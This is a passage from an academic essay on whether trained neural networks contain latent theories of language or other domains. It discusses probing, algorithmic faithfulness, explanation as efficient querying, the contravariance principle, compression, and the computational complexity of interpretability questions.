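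This disagreement is partly about the word "understanding", as kripken admits. But the designers already had all the knowledge that Guest and colleagues list before training began, when the network could not yet distinguish "the keys are" from "the keys is". Building the network did not tell them what it would later acquire about agreement, whether one calls that data or an algorithm. The preprint also gives no support to people who hope for a latent theory, because a network that only stores data contains no grammar to find.

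### Concepts in the activations

A probe may find information that the network never uses, so a successful probe does not establish the decoding reading. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three stricter tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Applied to the concept "plural subject", they would go as follows:

- Information: a probe can tell from the activations whether the subject is plural. In formal terms, the activations h(x) and the property Z have high mutual information, I(h(x); Z), which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
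- Use: when researchers remove this information from the activations, the network gets worse at choosing verbs.
- Misrepresentation: when researchers copy the relevant activations from a run on "the keys" into a run on "the key", the network becomes more likely to make the mistake of expecting "are".

The decoding reading is true of a theory if its main concepts pass all three tests. It is harder to show that the reading is false, because a better probe might succeed where others have failed.

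Even if probing succeeded completely, researchers could use it to look only for concepts that somebody had already thought of, as in the imagined search for c-command. Several teams have found dependencies, the links between words and the words they depend on, inside language models. Müller points out that the teams could do this because they already had the concept, which the linguist Lucien Tesnière had developed by the 1950s.

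Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, think a network may seem opaque because of the theory researchers use to study it. In their view, networks are not black boxes by nature. Most cognitive scientists explain the mind in terms of computations and representations, so they look for these in a network and call it opaque when they cannot find them. A different theory might make the same network easier to understand. Faries and Raja recommend one from ecological psychology, which explains behaviour through the information available in an animal's surroundings. Even if they are wrong about that theory, they may be right that a failed search is evidence only against the concepts researchers were looking for.

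### The same algorithm

Two systems can give all the same answers by different steps. Coltheart's *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology* describes a dispute in which this difference mattered to psychologists. People can read aloud irregular words such as "yacht" and made-up words such as "slint". Coltheart had explained this with two routes from print to speech: a mental dictionary for the irregular words and a set of rules for the made-up ones. Plaut and McClelland then trained a network that, they said, could read both kinds by a single route.

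They could not declare that the network had one route, because training had determined how it worked. They had to check whether some of its 100 hidden units had specialised in irregular words, and they found no sign of this. Coltheart was not convinced. About 700 of the roughly 3,000 training words were irregular, so there were far too few hidden units to give each irregular word its own. A larger network might have developed two routes.

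Coltheart distinguishes the network architecture, which the designers choose and therefore know, from the functional architecture, which training produces and which psychologists want to know. Because training starts from random weights, the same recipe may produce different functional architectures. So someone could establish the recipe reading and still not know the algorithm.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a standard for deciding whether a network follows a given algorithm. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations, layer by layer, on the inputs in question. It must also be "runnable", a requirement they take from Cao and Yamins. Researchers can go further and change a value midway through both the algorithm and the network to see whether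 the results still match, which is the idea behind causal abstraction. Carrying digits would fail as an explanation of the network that learned modular addition, although the network's sums are right. The Fourier method does much better.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that networks that generalise to new data hold implicit explanations of their own behaviour. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of how a network computes its outputs from its learned representations. In support, they adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in things like electrons. If physics were badly wrong about what exists, its success at predicting new results would be a miracle. Networks also predict new cases very well, so their representations probably correspond to something in the world.

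This argument isn't enough to show that networks contain latent theories. The skin-cancer classifiers that relied on rulers also picked up a real fact, but it was about how doctors photograph tumours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that some networks may have memorised answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". An ur-explanation primarily explains the network, and someone would still have to show that it includes a theory of the domain.

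### A short statement that people could recover

On the recovery reading, a short statement exists, and people could find it from the network with feasible effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "short" might mean that the statement's length grows more slowly than the number of weights and does not depend on the number of inputs. Length also depends on the reader, since "verbs agree with their subjects" is short only for someone who knows what a subject is. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore measure the length of an explanation relative to a background theory.

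There may be no such statement. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have been writing instruction books for Go for a long time, but nobody knows a compact set of rules for playing it at the highest level. Lillicrap and Kording expect any small set of rules for Go to leave out a lot that matters.

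Lillicrap and Kording suspect that recognising objects is more like Go, because so much of what people know about the world doesn't follow from any principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. At the time they wrote, engineers could not readily compress a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even then the result was unreadable.

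Language is probably a mixture. The spelling of "yacht" is like the facts about balloons, and agreement looks more like tic-tac-toe. A short theory might therefore exist for some of what a language model has learned, even if none exists for all of it. This would satisfy most linguists, who do not expect a grammar to list every fact about every word.

The best evidence for the recovery reading would be to recover a statement of the theory and test it by predicting the network's behaviour on new inputs. Lillicrap and Kording describe something more demanding. If researchers had a good language for describing trained networks, they could write a strong Go player or image recogniser directly, without training. Nobody could do this in 2019, and Lillicrap and Kording left open whether people ever would. They also mentioned that perhaps only a superhuman AI could understand such a network.

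Researchers have recovered theories from networks on a small scale. Goldsmith describes work by Plaut and Shallice in the early 1990s on networks that, after damage, made the errors typical of deep dyslexia. People with this disorder confuse words that look alike and words with related meanings. Plaut and Shallice varied the design and training of the network and found that the pattern of errors hardly changed. It seemed to depend on word meanings having become stable attractors, which are patterns of activity that the network settles into from similar patterns. This was not a complete surprise, since the earlier model they were investigating was already an attractor network. But they learned which of its many features was responsible, and they could state the finding in a sentence.

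Failures are less informative, because the statement might not exist or might just be too hard to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people could understand everything important about how such systems behave, given good enough explanations. They call this the strong principle of explanatory optimism and offer no argument for it. They also accept that finding the explanations may take a lot of computation. Proofs that certain questions about networks are intractable therefore bear on whether people can recover a theory, but leave open whether one exists.

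### Three hard cases

A table could, in principle, list every string of 20 English words and record whether speakers would accept each one as a sentence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table would need 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ rows, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. Nobody will ever build it, but it would correctly show whether speakers accept any given 20-word string.

If a theory only needs to make correct predictions, this table is a perfect theory of such strings, which is a good reason to require more. Whether its recipe contains a theory depends on its history, because someone could have produced exactly the same table by using a grammar or by asking speakers, without any grammar. The decoding and algorithm readings both fail because the table has no internal state that could stand for "plural subject", and finding a row doesn't involve working out what the subject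 is.

The recovery reading could still be true. A linguist could study the table's rows, notice regularities and write a grammar, much as linguists now do with speakers' judgements. So people might recover a theory from something that doesn't use that theory. The table would then be a source of evidence about English, and it would be misleading to say that the grammar had been hidden inside it.

The next case is a large number that someone has made by multiplying two primes. A small example is 8,633, which is 89 × 97 and is not the product of any other pair of primes. Anyone can find the factors of a number this small by trial. Now suppose the number is so large that no one could find its factors in any reasonable time. The factors are still fixed, they would fit on a few lines, and anyone who saw them could check them by multiplying.

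If the factors stand for the theory, half of the recovery reading holds, because the statement exists but people cannot get it. The person who chose the primes has a recipe that includes them. The whole-network and algorithm readings fail because the number is not a list of its factors and does not compute anything. The case also exposes a weakness in the information test for decoding, which can count information as present even when no one can extract it. The number determines its factors, so the mutual information between the two is as high as it can be, but no feasible probe could extract the factors from the digits.

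The last case is a complete record of a computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" of a network's output. For the XOR network with inputs 0 and 1, it has three lines:

- h1 = ReLU(0 + 1) = 1
- h2 = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0
- y = ReLU(1 − 2·0) = 1

This is a formal proof that the output is 1. Such a proof exists for every network and every input, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is typically neither concise nor illuminating. Even here, the three lines do not show what would happen if both inputs were on. A trace of GPT-3 predicting one word would contain roughly 175 billion multiplications. Reading one every second, without sleeping, would take about 5,500 years.

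The reader of a trace also has to work out what the numbers mean, and a person or machine can get this wrong. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes tests of this with small image classifiers.

In one session of this 2026 work, a language model was reading the weights of a network that sorted satellite images. It correctly linked a green feature to the output for trees, but labelled that output "frog" because it had mistaken the network for one that recognises animals. In another session, the model looked at 10 of the 78 hidden units in a classifier of cats and dogs. In those 10, the evidence for the network's choice was strongest at the top of the picture, and the model concluded that the network detected heads and ears. Across all 78 units, however, it was strongest in the second row from the top.

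A trace of one run is too narrow to be a theory of the domain, and it contains nothing about how training went. If the network represents plural subjects or follows the steps of a grammar, the trace will include an instance of this, but a single trace is not enough to train a probe or identify a general rule. The trace also doesn't help show that a short statement exists.

| Reading | Perfect lookup table | Large composite number | Full trace of one run |
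|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Yes, if correct predictions are enough | No | No |
| Recipe | Only if someone used a grammar to make it | Yes, if the recipe includes the primes | No |
| Decoding | No | No, not feasibly | Only if true of the network |
| Algorithm | No | No | Only if true of the network |
| Recovery | Yes, if people can find a short grammar in the rows | Half: the factors exist, but nobody can find them | Not from the trace alone |

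### What Piantadosi needs and what his critics attack

Piantadosi's case against generative grammar uses the whole-network reading, since he compares the trained model itself with the theories that linguists have written. On this reading, "the theory is certainly in there" is true, but only because the theory is the entire network. The lookup table would contain a theory in the same sense.

Piantadosi's gravity example, in which an ugly formula simplifies to a readable one, suggests a more interesting claim. If he means that language models are similar, he needs at least the first half of the recovery reading, that a readable statement exists. "Certainly" is then too strong. Networks play Go extremely well, but their success has not shown that what they have learned can be stated briefly, and Piantadosi allows that language may have no simple theory. The theory could be in the network as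 the factors are in the number, and he grants that it might be very hard to extract, so he does not need the second half.

Kodner and colleagues mostly criticize the whole-network reading, as Müller does with his replica of a brain. Müller also criticizes the recipe reading. These criticisms are good reasons for linguists not to accept a trained model in place of a grammar, but they don't count against a short statement that someone might still extract from the model, because that statement would give people the understanding the critics demand.

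Kodner and colleagues' argument that people need a theory of language to recognise one does apply to the recovery reading, but it makes recovery harder without ruling it out. The critics would have a stronger case if they could show that finding the statement is impractically hard. A grammar that was as hard to extract from a network as the factors of a very large number are to find would be of no use to a linguist, even if the network certainly contained it.

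## Explanation as something that can be queried efficiently

To judge how much this difficulty matters, we would benefit from an account of explanation that considers how much effort it takes to use an explanation. Rosa Cao, a philosopher, and Daniel Yamins, a computational neuroscientist, developed such an account in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) to defend neural networks as models of the brain. They require an explanatory model to describe the causal mechanism of the system it models (Part 1) and to be intelligible to people (Part 2).

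### When a network describes a mechanism

Their main example is the ventral visual pathway, the series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Neurons in V1, an early area, respond to edges. V4 comes later, followed by inferior temporal cortex (IT), where activity reflects the kind of object in view.

Cao and Yamins start from model-to-mechanism mapping (3M), a condition that Kaplan and Craver proposed in 2011. A model meets it if its variables correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) suggests that 3M may be too strict for current neuroscience, because it seems to require a fairly direct match between parts. Artificial units, for instance, do not fire in pulses as neurons do. Cao and Yamins reply that experimenters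 also leave out details, as when they average a neuron's pulses into a rate. They add two requirements for deciding which details a model may omit, and call the result 3M++.

First, the model must be "runnable". It has to take the same kind of input as the real system, including new instances, and produce the behaviour in question. A diagram with one box for each brain area omits too much to recognise anything.

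The other requirement is about how to match a model to a brain. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so even to compare two monkeys researchers need a rule for translating between them. In the higher visual areas they usually predict each neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of neurons in the other:

nᵢ(target, x) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ · nⱼ(source, x)

Here x is a picture, n is a neuron's response to it, and the numbers a are fixed for all pictures. Cao and Yamins propose that researchers may translate between a model and a monkey only in the way that works between two monkeys. This excludes some models that behave perfectly. For example, a network with one huge hidden layer can approximate anything a deep network computes, but no translation of this kind would match its single layer to a series of brain areas.

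Networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories do fairly well by these standards, although their training involves no brain data. Their top layers predict IT best, and their middle layers predict V4 best. The predictions accounted for about half the variation in IT responses. Cao and Yamins put the figure at about 87% after allowing for how imperfectly one monkey predicts another. The correlations they give (0.7 for the model, 0.8 between animals) seem to support a figure nearer 77%, which is still high.

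Other networks predict well but don't explain in this sense. Cao and Yamins mention networks that predict protein shapes but have layers that match neither the cell's protein-building machinery nor the physics of folding. They also describe a seven-layer network that reproduces a single neuron's responses, although the neuron has no seven parts corresponding to the layers. The three-body network that Kodner and colleagues mentioned may well be another example.

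A network can also meet 3M++ without containing a short theory. Cao and Yamins warn that concise descriptions between the levels of neurons and behaviour "may not exist" in real biological systems, and they do not expect to find anything like Marr's algorithmic level there. This gives little reason to hope for a readable grammar in a language model.

### Intelligibility as a grasp of dependencies

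In Part 2, Cao and Yamins hold that a system is intelligible when people understand how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it. These factors can be the system's parts or the goals and constraints that shaped it. People may grasp the dependencies directly, by picturing them, or indirectly, through "a suite of tools that allow us to efficiently query the explanation".

That phrase, from the introduction to the 2021 preprint, is the source of the idea that an explanation is something that can be queried efficiently. The preprint's own term is "cognitively manipulable", and it does not call explanations "cognitive artifacts". Its subtitle was "Constraint-based intelligibility", which Cao and Yamins (2024) changed to "Functional intelligibility and the contravariance principle" when they published Part 2 in *Cognitive Systems Research*.

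Their example of an easily manipulated explanation is a formula for the edge detectors in V1, known as Gabor filters:

g(x, y; f, θ) ∼ exp[−(x² + y²)/2] · exp[2πif(x cos θ + y sin θ)]

The first factor fades with distance from the centre of the filter. The second is a wave with frequency f and direction θ. If θ is 0, the wave varies only from left to right, so the filter responds to vertical edges. If θ is 90 degrees, it responds to horizontal edges. Anyone who can read the formula can tell without running the model that a model with no filters near 0 degrees will be bad at vertical edges.

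Deep networks predict the responses of V1 neurons considerably better than this formula does, but nobody can work out a network's predictions in their head. Cao and Yamins concede that the deep-network account is "quite a bit less tractable", and they think the extra mental effort is why people call networks opaque. They also see no good reason to expect a short formula for either a trained network or a brain.

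One recommended approach is to ask why the system has the features it has. In 1996, Olshausen and Field published a one-layer network trained to transmit pictures accurately while keeping total activity low. The network learned patterns much like Gabor filters, although nobody had built them in. This suggests that V1 has edge detectors because they are an efficient way to encode natural scenes. The explanation is short, and researchers can test it by changing either goal and retraining the network.

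Similarly, language networks probably keep track of subjects because this helps them predict verbs. This explains why a network would learn some rule for agreement, but it is not a theory of agreement because it doesn't identify the rule.

### The contravariance principle

A task can explain why a system works as it does only if few mechanisms can perform that task. If thousands of unrelated mechanisms would do equally well, the task does not explain why a brain or a network has the one it has. Cao and Yamins argue that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, so A cannot have more solutions than B.

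For example, a network might make a verb agree with the nearest noun before it, the first noun in the sentence, or the subject. All three rules work if the task contains only sentences like "the keys are here". Adding "the keys to the cabinet are here" rules out the nearest noun. Adding "the teacher says the students are late" rules out the first noun, so only agreement with the subject is left of the three.

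Cao and Yamins conclude from this that it may be better to start with a hard, realistic task than a simplified one. Experimenters often simplify a task and try to understand it fully before they move on to realistic versions, but a simple task may have many solutions that differ from each other and from the brain's.

Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology. But they also need the surviving solutions to be alike, which the tautology doesn't guarantee, because a smaller set can be more spread out on average. Suppose five solutions sit on a line at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10. The average distance between two of them is 4.4. If a harder task eliminates the middle three, the distance between the remaining two is 10. Their definition also leaves many tasks impossible to rank, because two tasks can differ without either including the other. They also accept that some features of brains are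 accidents of evolutionary history, which no task would explain.

Researchers can test whether solutions to hard tasks are more alike. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports experiments with recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves at each time step. According to a Kempner Institute summary, the experimenters trained 50 networks on each of several tasks, including memory and decision-making. On harder tasks, the networks' activity became more alike over time but their weights became less alike. The effects on behaviour were mixed.

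The researchers take this as support for the principle, and it does support the principle when networks are compared by their activity. But it also means that two networks can arrive at much the same process through very different weights, so whether the principle holds depends on the level of comparison. The experiments fit less well with Cao and Yamins's earlier suggestion that smaller networks would be more constrained, because larger networks were more alike in activity, weights and behaviour.

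Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call the original principle an informal philosophical idea and prove theorems about a more exact version. They measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a layer that must use the bend in their activation function (at zero for ReLU) for the network to solve the task. Suppose that, at two adjacent layers, weighted sums can translate one network's activations into another's. Weighted sums cannot remove a bend, so the units that produce the bends must match one to one. In a layer of d units, the fraction that match is at least m/d.

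If a task needs 80 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of a 100-unit layer must match, but only 0.8% of a 10,000-unit layer. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for minimal networks on hard enough tasks, a match at the last layer extends back through the earlier ones. The strong conclusions therefore apply to networks with few spare units, and it is unclear how close a large language model comes to that.

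### What "efficiently queryable" means

Cao and Yamins do not define efficient querying any further. To make it precise, one has to specify five things:

- **An artifact.** This is whatever people consult, such as a formula, a diagram or a program. *Cognitive Artifacts and Their Virtues in Scientific Practice* treats scientific representations in general as cognitive artifacts.
- **A user**, with certain knowledge and certain tools.
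- **A class of questions** that the user wants to answer.
- **A cost per answer**, in time or effort.
- **A cost of building** the artifact in the first place.

An artifact is efficiently queryable, for a given user and class of questions, if the user can get a correct answer to any question in the class with a feasible amount of work. This doesn't include the work of building the artifact. If building it takes B units of work and each answer takes c, then n answers take B + n·c in total.

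A table of Mars's position on each day from 1900 to 2099 has 73,049 rows. If a person needs 15 minutes to calculate a position by hand and 30 seconds to look one up, the table takes about 18,300 hours to make and saves 14.5 minutes per question. It therefore saves time overall only after about 75,600 look-ups, so it might be worth making for a navy but not for an astronomer with a single question.

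For latent theories, the building cost may be the main obstacle, because it includes the cost of extracting the theory from the network.

### Three questions about the planets

Suppose an astronomer has this table, Kepler's laws, and a neural network trained on the table. The astronomer wants to know where Mars will be on a certain date, what would happen if the Sun's mass doubled, and why planets retrace the same orbit instead of following a new path each time.

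The table gives the position immediately. Running the network once takes about 10,000 multiplications if it has 10,000 weights, which is trivial for a computer.

Kepler's laws take more work. They state that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of the orbital period T is proportional to the cube of the orbit's average size a. Take Mars a quarter of its period after its closest approach to the Sun. Its orbit has an eccentricity e of 0.0934, which measures how far the ellipse is from a circle. The astronomer has to find an angle E that satisfies

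M = E − e sin E

where M is a quarter of a full turn, or 1.5708 radians. No simple formula gives E, but one can start with E = M and repeatedly replace E with M + e sin E. This gives 1.6642, then 1.6638, and after that the fourth decimal stops changing. A little more trigonometry shows that Mars has gone about 100.6 degrees around the Sun. It has covered more than 90 because planets move faster when they are closer to the Sun.

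The table has no column for the Sun's mass, and the network has no input for it. Kepler's laws do not mention it either. Newton's theory adds what is missing:

T² = 4π²a³ / (GM☉)

Here G is the gravitational constant and M☉ is the Sun's mass. Doubling the mass divides the period by √2, so an Earth on an orbit of the same size would have a year of about 258 days. But the question could also mean that the mass doubles suddenly while the Earth keeps its present speed. The Earth would then move onto a narrower ellipse that brought it as close as a third of its present distance from the Sun, and its year would last about 141 days. With Newton's theory, the astronomer can notice that the question is ambiguous and answer both versions.

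As for why orbits close, Kepler's first law implies that they do, since an ellipse is a closed curve, but it gives no reason. Newton's theory does. If gravity weakens as 1/rᵖ, a planet on a nearly circular orbit turns through 360/√(3 − p) degrees between one closest approach and the next. When p is 2, that is exactly 360 degrees, and the orbit closes. If p were 2.1, it would be about 379 degrees, and the closest point would move on by 19 degrees each time. (Real orbits shift very slightly, mostly because the planets also pull on one another.)

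| | Table | Network | Kepler's laws | Newton's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of Mars | One look-up | One run | A page of arithmetic | The same, once Kepler's laws are derived |
| Doubling the Sun's mass | No answer | No answer | No answer | One line of algebra |
| Why orbits close | No answer | No answer | No reason given | A short derivation |
| What it took to build | Observations or long calculation | The table and a training run | Decades of observation and years of work | Kepler's laws and new mathematics |

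Engineers could give the network an extra input for the Sun's mass and train it on simulated planets around heavier stars. It would then give good answers about what would happen if the Sun's mass doubled. But someone would already need Newton's theory to make the simulations.

### Is a network already an explanation?

Running a trained network is a quick and correct way to find out what it outputs for any input. If an explanation only had to answer questions about outputs, every network and every pocket calculator would be a perfect explanation of itself. Cao and Yamins avoid this conclusion by asking for the dependencies between behaviour and the factors responsible for it.

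However, some questions about dependencies also take little computation to answer. Testing what h2 does in the XOR network takes one extra run, as does testing any single change to a network of any size. Questions that cover many possible changes at once, such as which units are enough to produce a given output, take more computation. A layer of 300 units has more than 10⁹⁰ subsets, far too many to try one by one, and establishing whether there is a faster way requires complexity theory.

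So a network can be queried efficiently for a narrow class of questions, and most of them are about the network itself rather than about English or the planets.

### Would an oracle explain anything?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's oracle only made predictions. An oracle that could answer every question, including "why" questions, would be as queryable as anything could be, but it seems odd to call the oracle itself an explanation of planets or of English.

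Distinguishing the oracle from its answers removes part of the oddness. If the oracle replies that orbits close because gravity follows an inverse-square law, and gives the derivation, the reply is an explanation and the user now has it. Even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could spell out a grammar. Five answers pick out one of 32 characters, so a grammar of 600,000 characters would take 3 million answers, or about five weeks at one a second. An oracle that could do this would contain a theory that people could recover.

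The user of a prediction-only oracle ends up with a list of facts. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) offers a way to describe how this differs from having an explanation. It defines a tool's transparency as the fraction of the tool's function that a user can reconstruct, and considers how much of the gain remains once the tool is taken away. An astronomer who loses a table of positions loses the positions, but one who has studied Newton's theory can still work out the length of a year after losing the copy. It therefore seems reasonable to require that an explanation's answers help the user with further questions, which answers that take little computation don't necessarily do.

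Current language models look a little like the generous oracle because they can sensibly explain why "the keys is" is wrong. But the explanation may come from grammar books in the training text, so it can be correct about English without giving any information about how the network chooses verbs.

### Does it depend too much on who is asking?

Kepler's laws are useless to someone who doesn't know what a sine is, and a large enough artificial intelligence might understand a network's weights as easily as a physicist reads Newton. If explanation depends on the user, it can seem that anything could count as an explanation.

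The philosopher Henk de Regt faced a similar problem with intelligibility. On his account, roughly, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation, as Cao and Yamins can with the Gabor formula. *Technological Understanding* (2025) defends this account against the charge of subjectivity. Different communities can have different standards, but the test is the same for all, and whether a community can use a theory in this way is a matter of fact. The same holds for efficient querying. For example, it is a matter of fact whether a trained linguist can get answers from a certain grammar in an afternoon.

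The test may need adjusting for fields without fundamental theories. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) notes that de Regt's idea suits physics best, while neuroscience has many models and no fundamental theory. It proposes broadening intelligibility to cover the use of models as well. This broader version is closer to what Cao and Yamins had in mind, and it makes tools important. Good interpretability software may let people query a network that nobody can query by reading its weights, and the artifact is then the network and the software together.

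Specifying who does the querying also removes an ambiguity from the claim that "the theory is in there". If only a superhuman machine could query the weights, they would be an explanation for that machine but not for linguists.

### Explanation as compression

Another view is that explaining something means describing it briefly. The table for Mars contains 219,147 numbers if each row gives three coordinates. An ellipse needs only six: two for its size and shape, three for its orientation in space, and one for where the planet starts. The ellipse is slightly wrong, so a fair comparison adds the length of the corrections needed to recover the table exactly. This standard, the length of the theory plus the length of its errors, is called minimum description length. Kepler's ellipse does far better than the table by this standard, which doesn't depend on how anyone uses either one.

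A trained network can also yield compressed descriptions. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes how Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. The network had to match points in the two images that came from the same point on an object. The researchers traced the signs and strengths of its weights and found that it mostly used negative weights to suppress wrong matches, where one might have expected positive weights to detect correct ones. They turned this strategy into a short mathematical model that other scientists could examine without the network.

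Shortness made that result easier to query, but shorter descriptions aren't always easier to query. Newton's laws describe three bodies in a few lines, yet predicting where the bodies will be can still take a lot of calculation. A table of logarithms is far longer than the definition of a logarithm, but for centuries people bought tables because they were faster to use. A compressed file is shorter than the text it came from, and nobody can read it. So compression seems to be a good sign of an explanation if the intended users can work with the short version.

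### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that the understanding a model gives neuroscientists trades off against its predictive accuracy. This would be puzzling if understanding consisted only of grasping truths, because a more accurate model should then provide more of it. Chirimuuta therefore prefers a "non-factivist" account, on which a model can provide understanding without being strictly true. V1 is a good example, because the Gabor formula is wrong in detail but much easier to think with and use than the more accurate deep network.

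Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner answer that there is no fundamental trade-off. They accept that networks are hard to understand, but they think neuroscientists can understand the brain better by combining what they learn from networks with the results of older methods. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) similarly recommends that scientists use large predictive models to inform interpretable ones, but still rely mainly on the interpretable ones for explanation and criticism.

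The history of astronomy supports Crook and Kästner's general point. Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' motions better than the older systems of circles and were also simpler, so accuracy and understanding improved together. Gonçalves and Welchman's work suggests that even an opaque network can lead to a model that people understand. Chirimuuta could reply that a distilled model may lose some of the network's accuracy, so the trade-off would return during distillation. That loss can be measured and will vary from case to case. It is substantial so far for V1, where the short formula still predicts the neurons less well than the deep network does.

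## How hard it is to answer questions about a network's insides

Questions about the subsets of a layer of 300 units may be easy to answer even though the number of subsets is huge. A road map also has a huge number of routes between two towns, and a navigation program finds the shortest one in a moment without trying them all. Computational complexity theory studies which problems allow shortcuts like this and which probably do not.

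### Tractable problems, hard problems and reductions

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size n of the problem. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, which means at most about nᶜ steps for some fixed power c. The class P contains these problems. If n is 300, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 27 million steps, which a computer can do in less than a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

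For many other problems, checking a proposed solution is quick but finding one seems slow. The standard example is CLIQUE. A graph consists of points (vertices) and lines between some of them (edges). A clique is a group of vertices with an edge between every pair, like a group of people who all know one another. If someone names ten people at a conference of 1,000, checking that they all know one another takes only 45 questions, one for each pair. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten to choose from.

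NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. It includes every problem in P. Most computer scientists believe it also includes problems outside P, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems using reductions, which are quick ways to turn any case of one problem into a case of another that has the same answer. If CLIQUE reduces to a problem B, a fast method for B would give a fast method for CLIQUE, so B is at least as hard as CLIQUE. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. CLIQUE is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

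An NP-hard problem can still be manageable if the difficulty comes from some quantity that stays small in practice. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates this with VERTEX COVER, which asks for k vertices that between them touch every edge of a graph. An algorithm can pick any edge that the chosen vertices do not touch yet. One of its two ends has to be in the solution, so the algorithm tries both and repeats. This produces at most 2ᵏ branches, or 1,024 for k = 10, however large the graph is. The obvious method for CLIQUE is to try every set of k vertices, so each extra member of the clique multiplies the work by roughly the size of the graph.

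A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(k)·nᶜ steps, where n is the input size, c is a constant, and f may grow very quickly but depends only on the parameter k. The class of such problems, FPT, lies inside a class called W[1], and CLIQUE is one of the hardest problems in W[1]. The conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] therefore means that CLIQUE is not fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the size of the clique.

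### Questions about a network's inputs

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) makes precise the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. It compares how hard it is to answer the same questions about different models.

They imagine a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. An author might want to know the fewest changes that would have reversed a rejection. Another might ask for a "sufficient reason", a set of features, such as having more than ten pages in a small font, that guarantees the verdict whatever the rest of the paper is like. One could also count how many possible papers with certain features the program accepts. Every feature in the formal version is a yes or a no.

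Barceló and colleagues asked these questions about three kinds of model. The first, free binary decision diagrams, are flow charts that check one feature at a time, never the same one twice on a path, and end in a yes or a no. The second, perceptrons, are single units that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. The third, multilayer networks, use ReLU in their hidden layers, as the XOR network does, and also output a yes or a no.

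| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k changes to the input reverse the verdict? | In P | In P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | In P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | In P | In P | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a yes? | In P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

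The other labels in the table also mean that a problem is probably intractable. In a coNP problem, a single counterexample shows that the answer is no. #P problems involve counting solutions, and the hardest of them are at least as hard as finding out whether any solution exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because they would stay hard even with a machine that solved NP problems instantly.

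The first row shows why layers matter. Suppose a perceptron accepts a paper if 3a + 2b + c is at least 4, and a paper with all three features scores 6. Removing feature a lowers the score to 3, so one change is enough to get the paper rejected. In general, one can reverse a perceptron's decision with the fewest changes by ranking the features by how far changing each would move the score in the needed direction, and starting at the top. This method doesn't work for every multilayer network, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. In the XOR network, switching on x1 changes the output from 0 to 1 if x2 is off and from 1 to 0 if x2 is on.

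All of these questions are at least as hard to answer for multilayer networks as for the other models, and usually harder. But the second row shows that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision diagrams and even for decision trees, which people usually regard as the most readable models. Whether a model can be queried efficiently therefore depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues claim only that complexity agrees with much of what people already believed about interpretability, not that it is the right definition.

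### The smallest circuit that does the job

We can ask all of these questions without looking inside the network. But researchers who hope to extract a latent theory want to know about the network's parts, and many expect this to be easier than studying a brain because they have full access.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, challenged this expectation. They imagined a researcher who has complete access to a network and wants to find a circuit that is enough to produce a given behaviour in response to a given stimulus. They proved that this task remains hard even without the usual obstacles, such as incomplete wiring diagrams.

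Adolfi and colleagues extended this work to the kind of network that engineers use. They count any subset of a multilayer network's units as a circuit, and they study two problems:

- **Minimum locally sufficient circuit.** Given a network M, an input x and a number u, is there a circuit C with at most u units such that C(x) = M(x)?
- **Minimum globally sufficient circuit.** Given M and u, is there a circuit C with at most u units such that C(x) = M(x) for every possible input x?

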